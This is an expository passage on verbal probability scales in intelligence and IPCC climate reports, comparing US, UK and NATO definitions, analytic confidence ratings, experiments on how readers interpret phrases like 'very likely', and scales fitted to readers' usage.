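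Kent and Foster set "possible" apart from the five levels. They wanted analysts to use it only for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to modify it. Kent gives the example of a three-legged horse, which can possibly win a race, but everyone knows the odds are terrible, so an analyst should state them. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because "serious" suggests odds without stating them. Wark's survey *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. Kent's rule about "possible" never became universal. The British scale now uses "realistic possibility" for chances a little below even, and an opinion article in *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication, proposes a scale on which "possible" means 30–50%.

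Some colleagues liked the chart and pinned it to their office walls, while others ignored it or laughed. Kent called the serious opponents "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians". They had three main arguments:

- Giving words artificial definitions creates false precision. One opponent compared Kent to a sociologist rather than a mathematician.
- Phrases such as "may well" convey a useful shade of meaning in cases where the evidence would not support "probably". Kent replied that this shade of meaning was itself a hint about odds, made without committing to any.
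- Many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer conveys it. Kent admitted that this was true and deplored it.

The third argument is about what readers do, so experiments can test it. The practical obstacles were just as great. Writers wanted synonyms, and the list of accepted ones kept growing, so a printed glossary would have been long and often out of date. Nobody on the drafting staff could tell the director of central intelligence that a handwritten revision used a forbidden word. Foster left early on, and Kent gave up on printing the chart at the back of every estimate.

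It was also unclear how to read some of the accepted synonyms when they were combined. Kent's list put both "we believe" and "likely" at about 75%. Multiplying them would make "we believe it is likely" mean about 56% (0.75 × 0.75). Kent thought this absurd and took the probability from "likely" alone, since writers add "we believe" out of modesty and seldom intend it to change the odds.

### The current American, British and NATO scales

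The US now has an official scale of the kind Kent wanted. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, set it out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203. Analysts must use one of two sets of seven terms. The first set appears in the table below. The second uses "remote", "highly improbable", "improbable", "roughly even odds", "probable", "highly probable" and "nearly certain" for the same probability ranges. ODNI strongly discourages mixing the sets, because a reader who sees both "likely" and "probable" may look for a difference between them. Analysts who mix them must add a note saying that the paired terms mean the same thing.

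Analysts across British intelligence use an updated version of the Probability Yardstick, which Defence Intelligence, the UK defence ministry's intelligence organisation, originally developed in the early 2000s (Defence Intelligence, 2023). The current probability ranges for its phrases come from *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts. PHIA also expects analysts who use any other probability wording to explain what it means.

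NATO has a coarser scale of five levels, which appears in a ratification draft of NATO's *AJP-2.1*, the alliance's doctrine for intelligence procedures.

| US, ICD 203 | UK yardstick | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | No separate term |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Highly unlikely: below 10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
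| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Highly likely: above 90% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | No separate term |

The American and British definitions appear to be current. The latest amendments to ICD 203 concern analysts' annual training and the office that handles complaints about analysis. PHIA had listed no update to its guidance by June 2026. It is less clear whether NATO's definitions are current, because one catalogue lists the agreement covering NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016) as current, while another lists NATO's June 2016 text as inactive.

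The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so it has no phrase for exactly 50%. Defence Intelligence says the gaps avoid a false impression of accuracy, since analysts can rarely tell a 76% chance from a 79% one. The American ranges share endpoints, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

Suppose analysts from all three systems agree that an attack has a 42% chance of happening. The American would call it "unlikely", the Briton would call it "a realistic possibility", and the NATO analyst would call it "an even chance". A minister who reads the three reports side by side could easily conclude that the analysts disagree. The systems also differ at other points on the scale:

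| Probability | Kent's chart | US | UK | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | No phrase | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| 42% | Chances about even | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | Even chance |
| 58% | Chances about even | Likely | Likely | Even chance |
| 85% | Probable | Very likely | Highly likely | Likely |

Readers can also make the opposite error, because the same phrase can mean different probabilities in different reports. "Highly unlikely" means 10–20% in a British report and below 10% in a NATO one. On all three current scales, a 70% chance is "likely" and a 30% chance is "unlikely". The scales differ mostly near the middle and towards the ends. A language model trained on documents from all three systems, and on far more text that follows none of them, has no single official meaning to learn for these phrases.

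PHIA says that its terms align as closely as possible with an average reader's understanding of them in context. The pooled averages support this for "likely" (66%) and for "very likely" (85%), if that phrase is close to "highly likely". But "unlikely" averages 20%, which is below the British range and at the bottom of the American one. Readers put "almost certain" at 92% on average, below the 95% at which both countries' ranges start. Many of these averages come from phrases shown without context, so they don't directly test PHIA's claim, but they suggest that a reader who never sees the official definitions will interpret some of these terms differently.

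### Analytic confidence as a separate rating

The same likelihood phrase can describe an estimate based on weak or strong evidence, as in the earlier example of two drug trials. A reader who knows the evidence is weak may decide to wait or collect more information before acting.

Intelligence agencies rate analytic confidence, the soundness of the basis for a judgment, as high, moderate or low. A language model's internal confidence, by contrast, is a probability. In Britain, PHIA bases the rating on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Analysts add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. NATO's definitions deal mainly with the evidence. High confidence requires good information from several kinds of source, and low confidence means that the information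 is fragmentary or comes from doubtful sources. Given good evidence about a fast-moving crisis, a NATO analyst might therefore report high confidence while a British analyst reports a lower rating.

The American system took longer to settle. A paper by researchers at the US National Intelligence University (NIU), completed in 2019 and released in 2024, traces its history. Analysts seldom gave explicit confidence levels before the early 2000s. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, which turned out to be badly wrong, included confidence levels without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether reports properly expressed uncertainty or confidence. The first version of ICD 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence but did not define it. Most agencies settled on the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most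 weight to source quality, while some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

Senior readers were confused when a likelihood phrase and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence. An analyst who writes "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" may mean that the best estimate is about 70% but the evidence is thin. A reader can easily take it to mean that an attack is unlikely. Readers may also take "high confidence" to mean "very likely", even when the analyst judges the chances to be even. In 2013, after complaints from such readers, the deputy director Robert Cardillo told analysts writing for the president's daily briefing to put the two ratings in separate statements. ODNI made this a general rule in 2015, and ICD 203 now forbids putting both in one sentence.

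NIU's researchers found that the confusion continued after 2015. They argue that the problem is more fundamental than sentence structure, because the same considerations affect both the likelihood and confidence ratings. In their hypothetical example, an analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But it makes no sense to say with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because weak evidence could not justify "almost certainly". Extreme probabilities usually need strong support, so readers will often see strong likelihood phrases and high confidence together, and may come to treat them as the same thing.

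The two ratings still differ near the middle of the scale, where a 50% estimate can rest on excellent evidence or almost none. NIU's researchers left open whether the agencies should clarify confidence levels, rebuild them, replace them or leave them alone. They noted that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. If most judgments get the same rating, readers can't use it to tell which ones are well supported.

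### Where readers see the definition

An official definition can help only if readers use it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested four ways of presenting the ICD 203 ranges. They recruited 924 members of the public, 53% of them Australian, from a pool of people who had signed up to hear about a larger research project. Each participant read eight statements from American intelligence reports published after 2015, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. "Very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" each appeared in two statements. Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats:

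- Brackets gave the official range in the sentence, directly after the phrase.
- A link opened the full table of definitions in a new window.
- A tooltip showed the range when the reader held the mouse pointer over the phrase.
- The control group saw the phrase alone, with no definition available.

After each statement, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability that they thought the report's authors meant. Wintle and colleagues then compared each participant's range with the official one. If the participant's range runs from L₁ to U₁ and the official range from L₂ to U₂, then

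overlap = 100% × [min(U₁, U₂) − max(L₁, L₂)] ÷ [max(U₁, U₂) − min(L₁, L₂)].

The numerator is the width the two ranges share, and the denominator is the distance from the lowest point in either range to the highest. Suppose a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, while ICD 203 defines it as 5–20%. The ranges share the 10 percentage points from 5% to 15%, and together they span the 19 points from 1% to 20%. The overlap is 10 ÷ 19, or 52.6%.

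The score is negative when the ranges don't meet. A participant who answered 40–60% for "very unlikely" would be 20 points away from the official range, and the two ranges together span 55 points, so the score would be −36%. Answers narrower than the official range also score lower, even when they fall entirely within it. An answer of 10–15% would score only 33%. An average overlap of 66% therefore doesn't mean that 66% of people understood the phrase, so it helps to check how often the best estimate fell inside the official range as well.

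| Format | Participants | Average overlap with ICD 203 | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range in brackets | 232 | 66% | 82% |
| Tooltip | 225 | 40% | 65% |
| Link to table | 231 | 39% | 64% |
| No guidance | 236 | 32% | 59% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. With them, about two more best estimates in every eight fell inside the official range, on average, than with no guidance. The tooltip and the table raised the average overlap by only seven or eight points. Budescu and colleagues (2009) had already found that brackets helped with statements from climate reports.

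One reason is that many people never looked at the definitions. Only 47% of the table group opened the table, and they did so for an average of two statements out of eight. In the tooltip group, 46% of those who answered a question about the tooltip said they had used it, on average for four or five statements. Wintle and colleagues had already added instructions pointing it out, because only four of 12 people in a pilot had noticed it. Among people who used the definitions at least once, the average overlap was 49% in the tooltip group and 44% in the table group. These people may have been more careful readers to begin with, since they chose to look, but they still scored well below the brackets group, perhaps because most of them answered several statements without checking.

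Even when the sentence included the official range in brackets, 18% of best estimates fell outside it. Some readers may have overlooked the numbers, and others may have doubted that the authors meant them. Participants who did better on a short numeracy test tended to match the definitions more closely, but the correlation was modest, at 0.25. Political orientation was not clearly related to best estimates.

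"Unlikely" was the hardest phrase to interpret correctly, followed by "very unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". The width of the official ranges can't explain this, because the negative ranges mirror the positive ones ("unlikely" covers 20–45% and "likely" covers 55–80%, for example). Yet best estimates had standard deviations of about 21 points for the negative phrases, compared with 13 for the positive ones. Wintle and colleagues suggest that a negative phrase draws attention to an event not happening without naming what happens instead, or that people get less practice at judging unlikely events because they notice events more when they happen than when they don't. The experiment did not test either explanation.

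Participants' average best estimates for the two milder phrases were also further from 50% than the midpoints of the official ranges. The average was 29% for "unlikely", whose midpoint is 32.5%, and 73% for "likely", whose midpoint is 67.5%. When 809 people from the same pool gave numbers for the phrases without a surrounding statement, the average for "unlikely" fell to 22%. They also gave "almost certainly" lower numbers than ICD 203 does, and "almost no chance" higher ones. Wintle and colleagues used these answers to derive a scale from ordinary usage, as Ho and colleagues had done with intelligence analysts' answers.

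The experiment is good evidence that an official definition helps when it appears beside the word, and that a definition one click away does little for most readers. The effect might be larger or smaller for people who read intelligence reports at work. Wintle's participants were volunteers from the public with no decision to make, while an official who reads such reports every week may have learned the scale or become used to interpreting it differently. Participants could also copy the range from the brackets, so their answers don't show whether they would remember the definition when they next saw the word alone.

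The experiment also did not measure whether people who agree on what a phrase means make better decisions. A reader who knows that "unlikely" means 20–45% may still be less willing to act because the wording is negative, as readers were in the earlier experiment on a migraine treatment. If an analyst puts the chance at 42% when the evidence supports 70%, adding the range in brackets communicates the wrong estimate more clearly but does not correct it.

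ICD 203 doesn't require analysts to print the range after each phrase, and British policy is to use terms instead of numerical probabilities so that judgments don't look more exact than they are. Resistance to printing numbers may not last. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial by Barnes in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which figures such as "1/10" followed likelihood phrases. Analysts objected at first that the numbers would look like the result of a calculation, but Barnes reported that they grew used to the practice and paid closer attention to their judgments.

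## Standard phrases in climate reports

Most readers of a climate report have nobody to ask what a phrase means, whereas an official who reads an intelligence report can ask the analyst, as the State Department's planning chief asked Kent. The IPCC has 195 member governments, and its main findings reach the public in many languages, mostly through the press. According to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a committee prepared for two workshops in February, scientists draft each report and governments then negotiate its summary for policymakers line by line.

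### Ranges that contain one another

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) define the panel's seven main likelihood phrases in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

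Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

Most of these ranges are nested, unlike those in the intelligence scales. "Likely" extends to 100%, so it includes everything that is "very likely", which includes everything that is "virtually certain". A finding with a 96% probability is "more likely than not", "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely".

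Nesting is useful when authors can't estimate a probability precisely. Suppose the evidence puts it between 75% and 95%. "Very likely" would overstate the evidence, because the probability may be below 90%. If "likely" stopped at 90%, it might be wrong too, but the nested "likely" covers the whole range.

The disadvantage is that a listener who hears "likely" tends to assume that "very likely" would have been too strong. That assumption will often be correct, since Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to choose the most informative wording, but the definition doesn't imply it. Budescu, Por and Broomell pointed out in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that the panel's earlier table did not specify whether the ranges overlapped. They suspected that most people would find overlapping ranges confusing, though they had no data on this. The European Food Safety Authority's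 *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adapts the panel's scale but removes the overlap, so that "likely" means 66–90%.

The boundaries are also meant to be "fuzzy", so authors need not treat 65% and 67% as fundamentally different. In the official guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full probability distribution or a numerical range such as 90–95% over these phrases when authors have enough information.

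### Confidence from evidence and agreement

Like intelligence agencies, the panel rates the basis for a finding separately from its likelihood. Authors first judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then judge the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two judgments to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement should mean more confidence, but no formula sets the level, so two author teams could give different levels to the same combination.

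The confidence levels have no numerical meaning. They had one in the guidance for the panel's fourth assessment, published in 2007, but the panel removed it in the 2010 note and told authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". A reader who takes "high confidence" to mean an 80% chance is therefore adding a number that the panel deliberately left out.

Which rating authors use depends on how much they know:

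| What the authors can establish | What they report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly known or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change, or its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| A range for a quantity | A likelihood or probability for that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood phrase, if confidence is high or very high |
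| A full probability distribution | The distribution itself or its percentiles, if confidence is high or very high |

Most findings therefore carry either a confidence level or a likelihood phrase. A likelihood phrase without a confidence level means that confidence is at least high. This avoids some of the trouble that American analysts had with sentences that contained both ratings, but only for readers who know the rule. The note also forbids using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows, but few readers could guess that from the words.

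### The Illinois experiment

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested the scale on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report, including a prediction that heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent. "Very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" appeared in three sentences each, and "more likely than not" in one. After each sentence, volunteers gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability they thought the panel intended.

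The first of four groups saw the phrases with no definitions. The second saw the official table first and could reopen it at any time. The third saw the official range beside each phrase, and the fourth saw a narrower range, 5 or 10 percentage points wide, within the official one.

Budescu and colleagues first checked whether a participant's whole range fell within the official one. This is a strict test, since anyone whose lowest value for "very likely" was 85% would fail it. Leaving out "more likely than not", only 6% of ranges passed in the group without definitions and 13.5% in the group with the table. Best estimates did better, but 53% still fell outside the official range when the sentence contained no numbers. With numbers in the sentence, 41% did. The median estimates show where the trouble lay:

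| Phrase | Official range | Median without numbers in the sentence | Median with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |

When the phrases appeared without numbers, the typical participant did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". The median for "very likely" was close to the official range, but a quarter of participants put it below 70%. Participants also gave narrower ranges of their own when the numbers they saw were more precise. Their ranges for "very likely" typically spanned 11 percentage points when they saw the narrow version and 23 when they saw the official one.

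The wording of the sentences may explain some of the difficulty with the negative phrases. To get enough examples, the researchers had reworded four of the panel's statements, and three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, such as the claim that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. A reader who overlooked the "not" would give a high number. The double negatives can't be the whole explanation, because Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* that negative phrases cause problems of their own.

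### Surveys in the United States and 23 other countries

The 2012 survey by Budescu, Por and Broomell used a nationally representative American sample, and the results were worse. Wintle and colleagues report that 21% of best estimates fell inside the official ranges when participants had no definitions, 19% when they had the table available, and 30% when the ranges appeared in the text.

Two years later, Budescu and three colleagues published a much larger survey, with 25 samples from 24 countries, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. Budescu (2016) summarised it for the panel in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, two for each of the four phrases. One group could open the official table through a link, and the other saw the range in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table group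 opened it only about one time in eight. These are the shares of best estimates that fell inside the official range:

| Phrase | Table available | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

Random guesses between 0 and 100 would fall inside the official range about 10% of the time for the two outer phrases and a third of the time for the inner two, or 22% on average. The table group did barely better, at 27%. Printing the range in the sentence helped most with the outer phrases, where it roughly doubled the share of correct readings. Even with the range printed, 60% of estimates fell outside it.

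These figures count only hits and misses, so answers of 88% and 30% for "very likely" are both simply misses. The average overlap between a participant's range and the official one, which gives partial credit, also improved, from 18.5% to 33.6%.

In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and printing the ranges helped consistently across samples and languages. The same phrase can still convey different numbers in different places, as the comparison of Chinese and British readers showed. The 2014 survey found that printing the ranges made readings more alike across languages, as expected, since "greater than 90%" needs much less interpretation than a translated adverb.

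### What a reader misses at 70%

Readers' interpretations can be much closer to 50% than the panel's definitions. In the American survey, respondents on average took "likely" to mean 54% and "unlikely" to mean 44%. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports averages of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely" from the same team's research. Those two averages are only 21 points apart, while the panel's definitions of the phrases are at least 80 points apart.

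Averaging may explain part of this. Someone who misreads "very likely" can be wrong by 90 points in one direction but by only 10 in the other, so careless answers pull the average toward the middle. But carelessness would have to be very common to explain all of it. If careful readers put "very likely" at 95% and everyone else guessed at random, nearly three-quarters of the sample would have to be guessing to bring the average down to 62%. In the Illinois experiment, the median for "very unlikely" was also far too high, even though a few wild answers hardly affect a median.

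A milder misreading can still be expensive. Suppose the panel says storms will "very likely" get worse, meaning a probability of at least 90%, and a coastal town reads this as 70%. The town can spend $8 million on defences that would prevent $10 million of damage if storms do get worse. At 70%, the defences would prevent $7 million of damage on average, so the town doesn't build them. At 90%, they would prevent $9 million, so the misreading costs the town at least $1 million on average.

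The error grows when a conclusion depends on more than one finding. If a plan needs two independent findings to be true and each is "very likely", the chance that both are true is at least 81% (0.9 × 0.9). The reader would calculate 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and think the plan will probably fail.

A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% also misses scientific progress. The panel judged it "likely" in 2001 that humans were causing global warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. Under the panel's official definitions, the maximum chance that it was wrong fell from about a third to a tenth and then to a twentieth. In 2007, this reader would have thought the panel was about as confident as it had been in 2001.

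Reading these phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended doesn't always make climate change seem less threatening. The 2007 report called it "very unlikely" that a major system of Atlantic currents would undergo a large, abrupt change this century. A reader who takes that to mean 33% has more than tripled the panel's upper limit of 10%.

### Why readings move toward the middle

Ordinary usage explains some of the misreading. The pooled average for "very likely" (85%) is just below the panel's range for that phrase, and the average for "likely" (66%) is at the edge of its range, so many ordinary readings would count as wrong. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reached a similar conclusion from the American answers in the 2014 survey, and proposed wider ranges for the outer phrases. But ordinary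 usage doesn't explain an average of 62% for "very likely", and vagueness can't easily explain why so many people missed a range they had just read.

The nesting of the ranges explains less than it seems to, because a reader who wrongly thinks that "likely" stops at 90% will still give a best estimate between 66% and 90%, inside the official range. The format of the numbers may matter more. The 2014 survey printed only one boundary, as in "greater than 90%", and research reviewed by EFSA found that people given a single boundary usually choose a number near it, even when the permitted range is wide. In the Illinois experiment, the median for "very likely" with numbers was exactly 90%. Wintle and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Harris, Por and Broomell in which people gave less moderate readings when they saw both ends of the range, such as "66–100%", than when they saw only "> 66%".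 This suggests the panel could reduce the effect a little by printing "90–100%". Showing both ends may also be one reason bracketed ranges did better with intelligence reports, although the two experiments also differed in their topics, participants and scales.

Readers' own views could also contribute. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net that some participants may have let their opinions influence their estimates, even though the instructions asked only what the authors meant. Doubts about climate science could move estimates toward the middle from both ends of the scale, because several of the "unlikely" sentences rejected alternatives to human-caused warming. The American survey found that readings varied with ideology and beliefs about the climate, but the Illinois experiment found no consistent pattern. Printed ranges helped people in the American survey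 whatever their views. Beliefs probably explain some of the differences between readers better than they explain the shift toward the middle, which appeared in all 25 samples.

Readers may also disagree about what the event is. Two people who read that a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents is "very unlikely" may assign it different probabilities because they differ over what counts as large, even if they understand "very unlikely" in the same way. Budescu and colleagues found that readers assigned higher probabilities to "likely" in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a rise in sea level of a stated number of metres, though the events also differed in other ways. The researchers advised the panel to use likelihood phrases mainly for precisely defined events.

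### A scale for authors

The scale could be useful even if the public misreads it, because a team that may write "very likely" only at 90% or above has to discuss whether the evidence supports a probability that high. Kent's colleagues never had that discussion about Yugoslavia. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to record how they assessed the evidence behind each key finding. They also suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group talks, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

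The policymakers who receive the reports may also understand the phrases better than the public does. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft the 2014 summary on reducing emissions, told Verma and colleagues that representatives of 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had seriously objected. Another author, Shreekant Gupta, thought the panel should consider the survey carefully.

A lack of objections is poor evidence that readers understand a phrase, since nobody on Kent's board objected to "serious possibility" either. Expertise may not solve the problem. Patt and Dessai (2005) surveyed climate change experts and concluded that the panel's approach left room for biased and inconsistent responses. Participants in *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* did better, in most cases matching the panel's phrases to broadly correct probabilities,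 but several still wanted the numbers printed alongside.

The scale also disciplines authors only in part. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) shows that the panel calculates likelihoods with both frequentist methods, which treat a probability as how often something would happen over many repetitions, and Bayesian methods, which treat it as a degree of belief given the evidence. Two findings can therefore both be "very likely" without the 90% meaning quite the same thing. Whatever discipline the scale does impose would be just as strong with the range printed after each phrase, so this defence of the scale is not an argument against printing the numbers.

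### The panel's response

Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, an article by one of Budescu's co-authors, says that the IPCC amended its guidelines partly because of the 2009 experiment. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and recommended stating likelihoods in numbers as well as words. In an annex to its 2010 guidance note, the IPCC replied that the fifth assessment would display the definitions more often and that authors should give more precise numbers where they could, but it did not require a range after each phrase. In 2014, Mother Jones found that the numbers still appeared only in a footnote to the summary for policymakers and in a box in the technical report.

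Budescu made the case again at an IPCC meeting on communication in Oslo in February 2016. He asked the panel to print a numerical range with every likelihood phrase, let authors narrow that range when the evidence allowed, and replace the nested ranges with ranges that don't overlap and are closer to ordinary usage.

The panel does not appear to have adopted these proposals or issued new uncertainty guidance for its current seventh assessment. The background paper for the February 2026 workshops, which the panel has not formally endorsed, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for qualifying findings. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, also deals with applying the existing framework. Changes are still possible. The panel scheduled the first expert review of the seventh assessment's physical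 science volume for August to October, and more reviews will follow (IPCC, 2026). It is also due to review its general procedures, which it last revised substantially in 2010 and 2011. The February workshops were also meant to recommend ways to strengthen uncertainty assessments through systematic literature reviews. Such reviews could improve the probabilities that report authors estimate, but readers would still have to infer those probabilities from the phrases.

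## Scales fitted to readers, and numbers beside words

An organisation can create a fitted scale by asking readers what the phrases already mean to them and setting the ranges to match, instead of teaching them an official scale. Ho and colleagues observe that small committees of experts wrote most existing scales and seldom tested how their audiences understood the phrases. The researchers built fitted scales for climate reports and intelligence analysis, and compared them with the official ones.

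### Where to put a boundary

The peak-value method needs only one best estimate per reader for each phrase. It puts the boundary between two neighbouring phrases at the probability that as many readers chose for one as for the other. In this invented example, 100 readers gave best estimates for "likely" and "very likely". The few readers missing from each row chose values not shown in the table.

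| Best estimate | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers choosing it for "likely" | 18 | 26 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Readers choosing it for "very likely" | 3 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 22 |

Twenty readers take "likely" to mean 75%, while 12 take "very likely" to mean that. At 80%, "very likely" leads by the same margin, so the curves cross halfway between, at 77.5%. No other boundary between the two phrases puts fewer readers on the wrong side. Lowering it to 72.5% would move those 12 readers to the right side, but the 20 to the wrong side.

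The membership method uses each reader's whole membership function, the curve showing how well each probability fits a phrase. Researchers average the curves over all readers and put the boundary where the averages for two phrases cross. Take two invented readers. Reader A is the one from the earlier example, whose lowest, best and highest values were 55%, 70% and 90% for "likely", and 70%, 85% and 95% for "very likely". Reader B gives 50%, 60% and 80% for "likely", and 60%, 80% and 100% for "very likely". With triangular curves, the fits are:

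| Probability | "Likely": A | B | Average | "Very likely": A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The fitted scale switches from "likely" to "very likely" just below 75%. A scale fitted to Reader A alone would switch at about 79%, and one fitted to Reader B alone at 70%, so the shared boundary is a compromise between them.

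### A fitted scale for climate reports

For the climate scale, Ho and colleagues reanalysed answers from the international survey of 2014. Between 331 and 352 Americans had given their lowest, best and highest values for each of four phrases on its own, outside any sentence. Their answers set these ranges:

| Phrase | IPCC | Peak value | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |
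| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 65–100% | 75–100% |

The fitted "likely" starts below 50% because the scale has only four phrases and no gaps, which leaves "unlikely" and "likely" to divide the middle between them. Including "about as likely as not" would have separated them. Ho and colleagues note that the ranges depend on how many phrases a scale has and whether it has fixed points in the middle and at the ends, so a range fitted for one list of phrases can't simply be copied into another.

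They then tested the scale on people who had not helped to build it, using British and Australian answers to the survey's eight IPCC sentences. On average, 40% of best estimates fell inside the peak-value ranges, 43% inside the membership ranges, and about 26% inside the official ranges. The paper's separate figures for each country are slightly higher, at 41–50% for the fitted scales. The official scale did worse even though participants could open its table and had never seen the fitted ranges.

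Luck explains little of this improvement, although wider ranges do contain more answers by chance. The four fitted ranges cover the whole scale without overlapping, so a random guess would fall inside the intended range 25% of the time on average, compared with 22% for the official ranges. The official scale did about 4 points better than guessing, and the fitted scales did 15 to 18 points better.

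Refitting the scale thus helped about as much as printing the official ranges did in the full survey, where correct readings rose from 27% to 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend combining phrases with numbers, but they did not test a fitted scale with its ranges printed in the sentence.

### Fitted scales for intelligence reports

For the intelligence scale, 34 Canadian analysts rated how well each of 11 probabilities (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) fitted eight phrases. Another 27 analysts, from Britain, did a similar task. Ho and colleagues checked how often the probability a British analyst thought best fitted a phrase fell inside the range each scale gave for that phrase. This happened 79% of the time for the membership scale and 58% for the peak-value scale, compared with 53% for the American official scale and 56% for the British one.

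The results for individual phrases, in Ho and colleagues' supplement, are less favourable to fitting than those averages:

| Phrase | US range | Membership range | British analysts inside US range | Inside membership range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 1–5% | 0–10% | 0% | 76% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 10–20% | 80% | 76% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 20–40% | 63% | 63% |
| Probably | 55–80% | 50–80% | 84% | 68% |
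| Very likely | 80–95% | 80–90% | 79% | 75% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 90–100% | 12% | 96% |

All of the fitted membership scale's advantage over the American scale comes from the two outermost phrases. When Ho and colleagues left them out, the American scale scored 81% and the membership scale 79%. The test also put the American scale's end ranges at a disadvantage. If the British analysts rated only multiples of 10, as the Canadians did, no single rating could fall between 1% and 5% or 95% and 99%. An analyst's answer could fall in those ranges only if the analyst rated two neighbouring values, such as 90% and 100%, as equally good.

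The results are worse for the British scale of the time, which defined "probable" as 55–70%. Only 24% of the British analysts' readings fell in that range. Their average for "probably" was 79%, which is also above the current British range of 55–75%. For most phrases, their readings agreed more with the American scale than with the British one.

Some official scales may draw distinctions too fine for any choice of ranges to make clear to readers. The Canadian analysts' curves for "very likely" and "almost certainly" were practically the same, with average peaks about two points apart or less. A reader like them would not notice a change in likelihood when an analyst moved from one phrase to the other, although the American, British and IPCC scales all divide the top of the scale.

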